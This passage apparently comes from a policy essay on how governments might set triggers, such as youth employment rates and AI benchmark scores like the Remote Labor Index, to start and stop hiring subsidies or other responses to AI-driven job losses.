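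Tests of AI's abilities give the earliest warning. Tawil suggests following several, including the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI completes freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best system he cites did so on 4.17% of projects in March 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2. A rise that fast is a good reason to prepare, but it doesn't show how many people employers will stop hiring. A government could reasonably respond to test scores with cheap preparations, such as updating the computer systems that pay benefits, and wait for a change in employment or pay before spending on workers.

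A policy that takes effect when conditions such as unemployment worsen shouldn't depend on proof that AI caused the change. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a proposal to tax the units of text that AI models process and spend the money on work such as building homes and caring for children if AI causes mass unemployment. If a law like that required officials to establish the cause first, they would have to settle the research dispute before they could act, which the trigger was meant to avoid. Causes are easiest to identify after a sudden shock. Anthropic notes in its labour market research that nobody needed sophisticated statistics to explain why unemployment jumped in the first weeks of the pandemic. AI's effects may be slower and harder to separate from those of other causes.

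The government can also use the youth programme's possible losses to judge how sensitive a trigger should be. A false alarm wastes 2 and a missed harm forfeits 4, so the government should accept a trigger even if up to two in every three alarms are false. A more expensive or less reversible policy would need a more reliable trigger.

For example, a hiring subsidy could begin when the employment rate among non-student 22- to 25-year-olds stays at least two percentage points below a baseline for two quarters. The baseline would be the average rate for the same quarter in three named years. The subsidy would end when the rate returned to the baseline. The national statistics agency would publish the rate, and nobody would need an exposure score. A graduate who started looking for work in June might still have to wait until the new year for help, so this would be a poor trigger if a few months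 without work did lasting damage.

The trigger might also stay off even if young people moved from jobs in banks to jobs in shops. Adding a measure of their pay would detect that change if they earned less. If they earned as much as before, the government would have to decide whether losing the career they had trained for was a harm it wanted to prevent.
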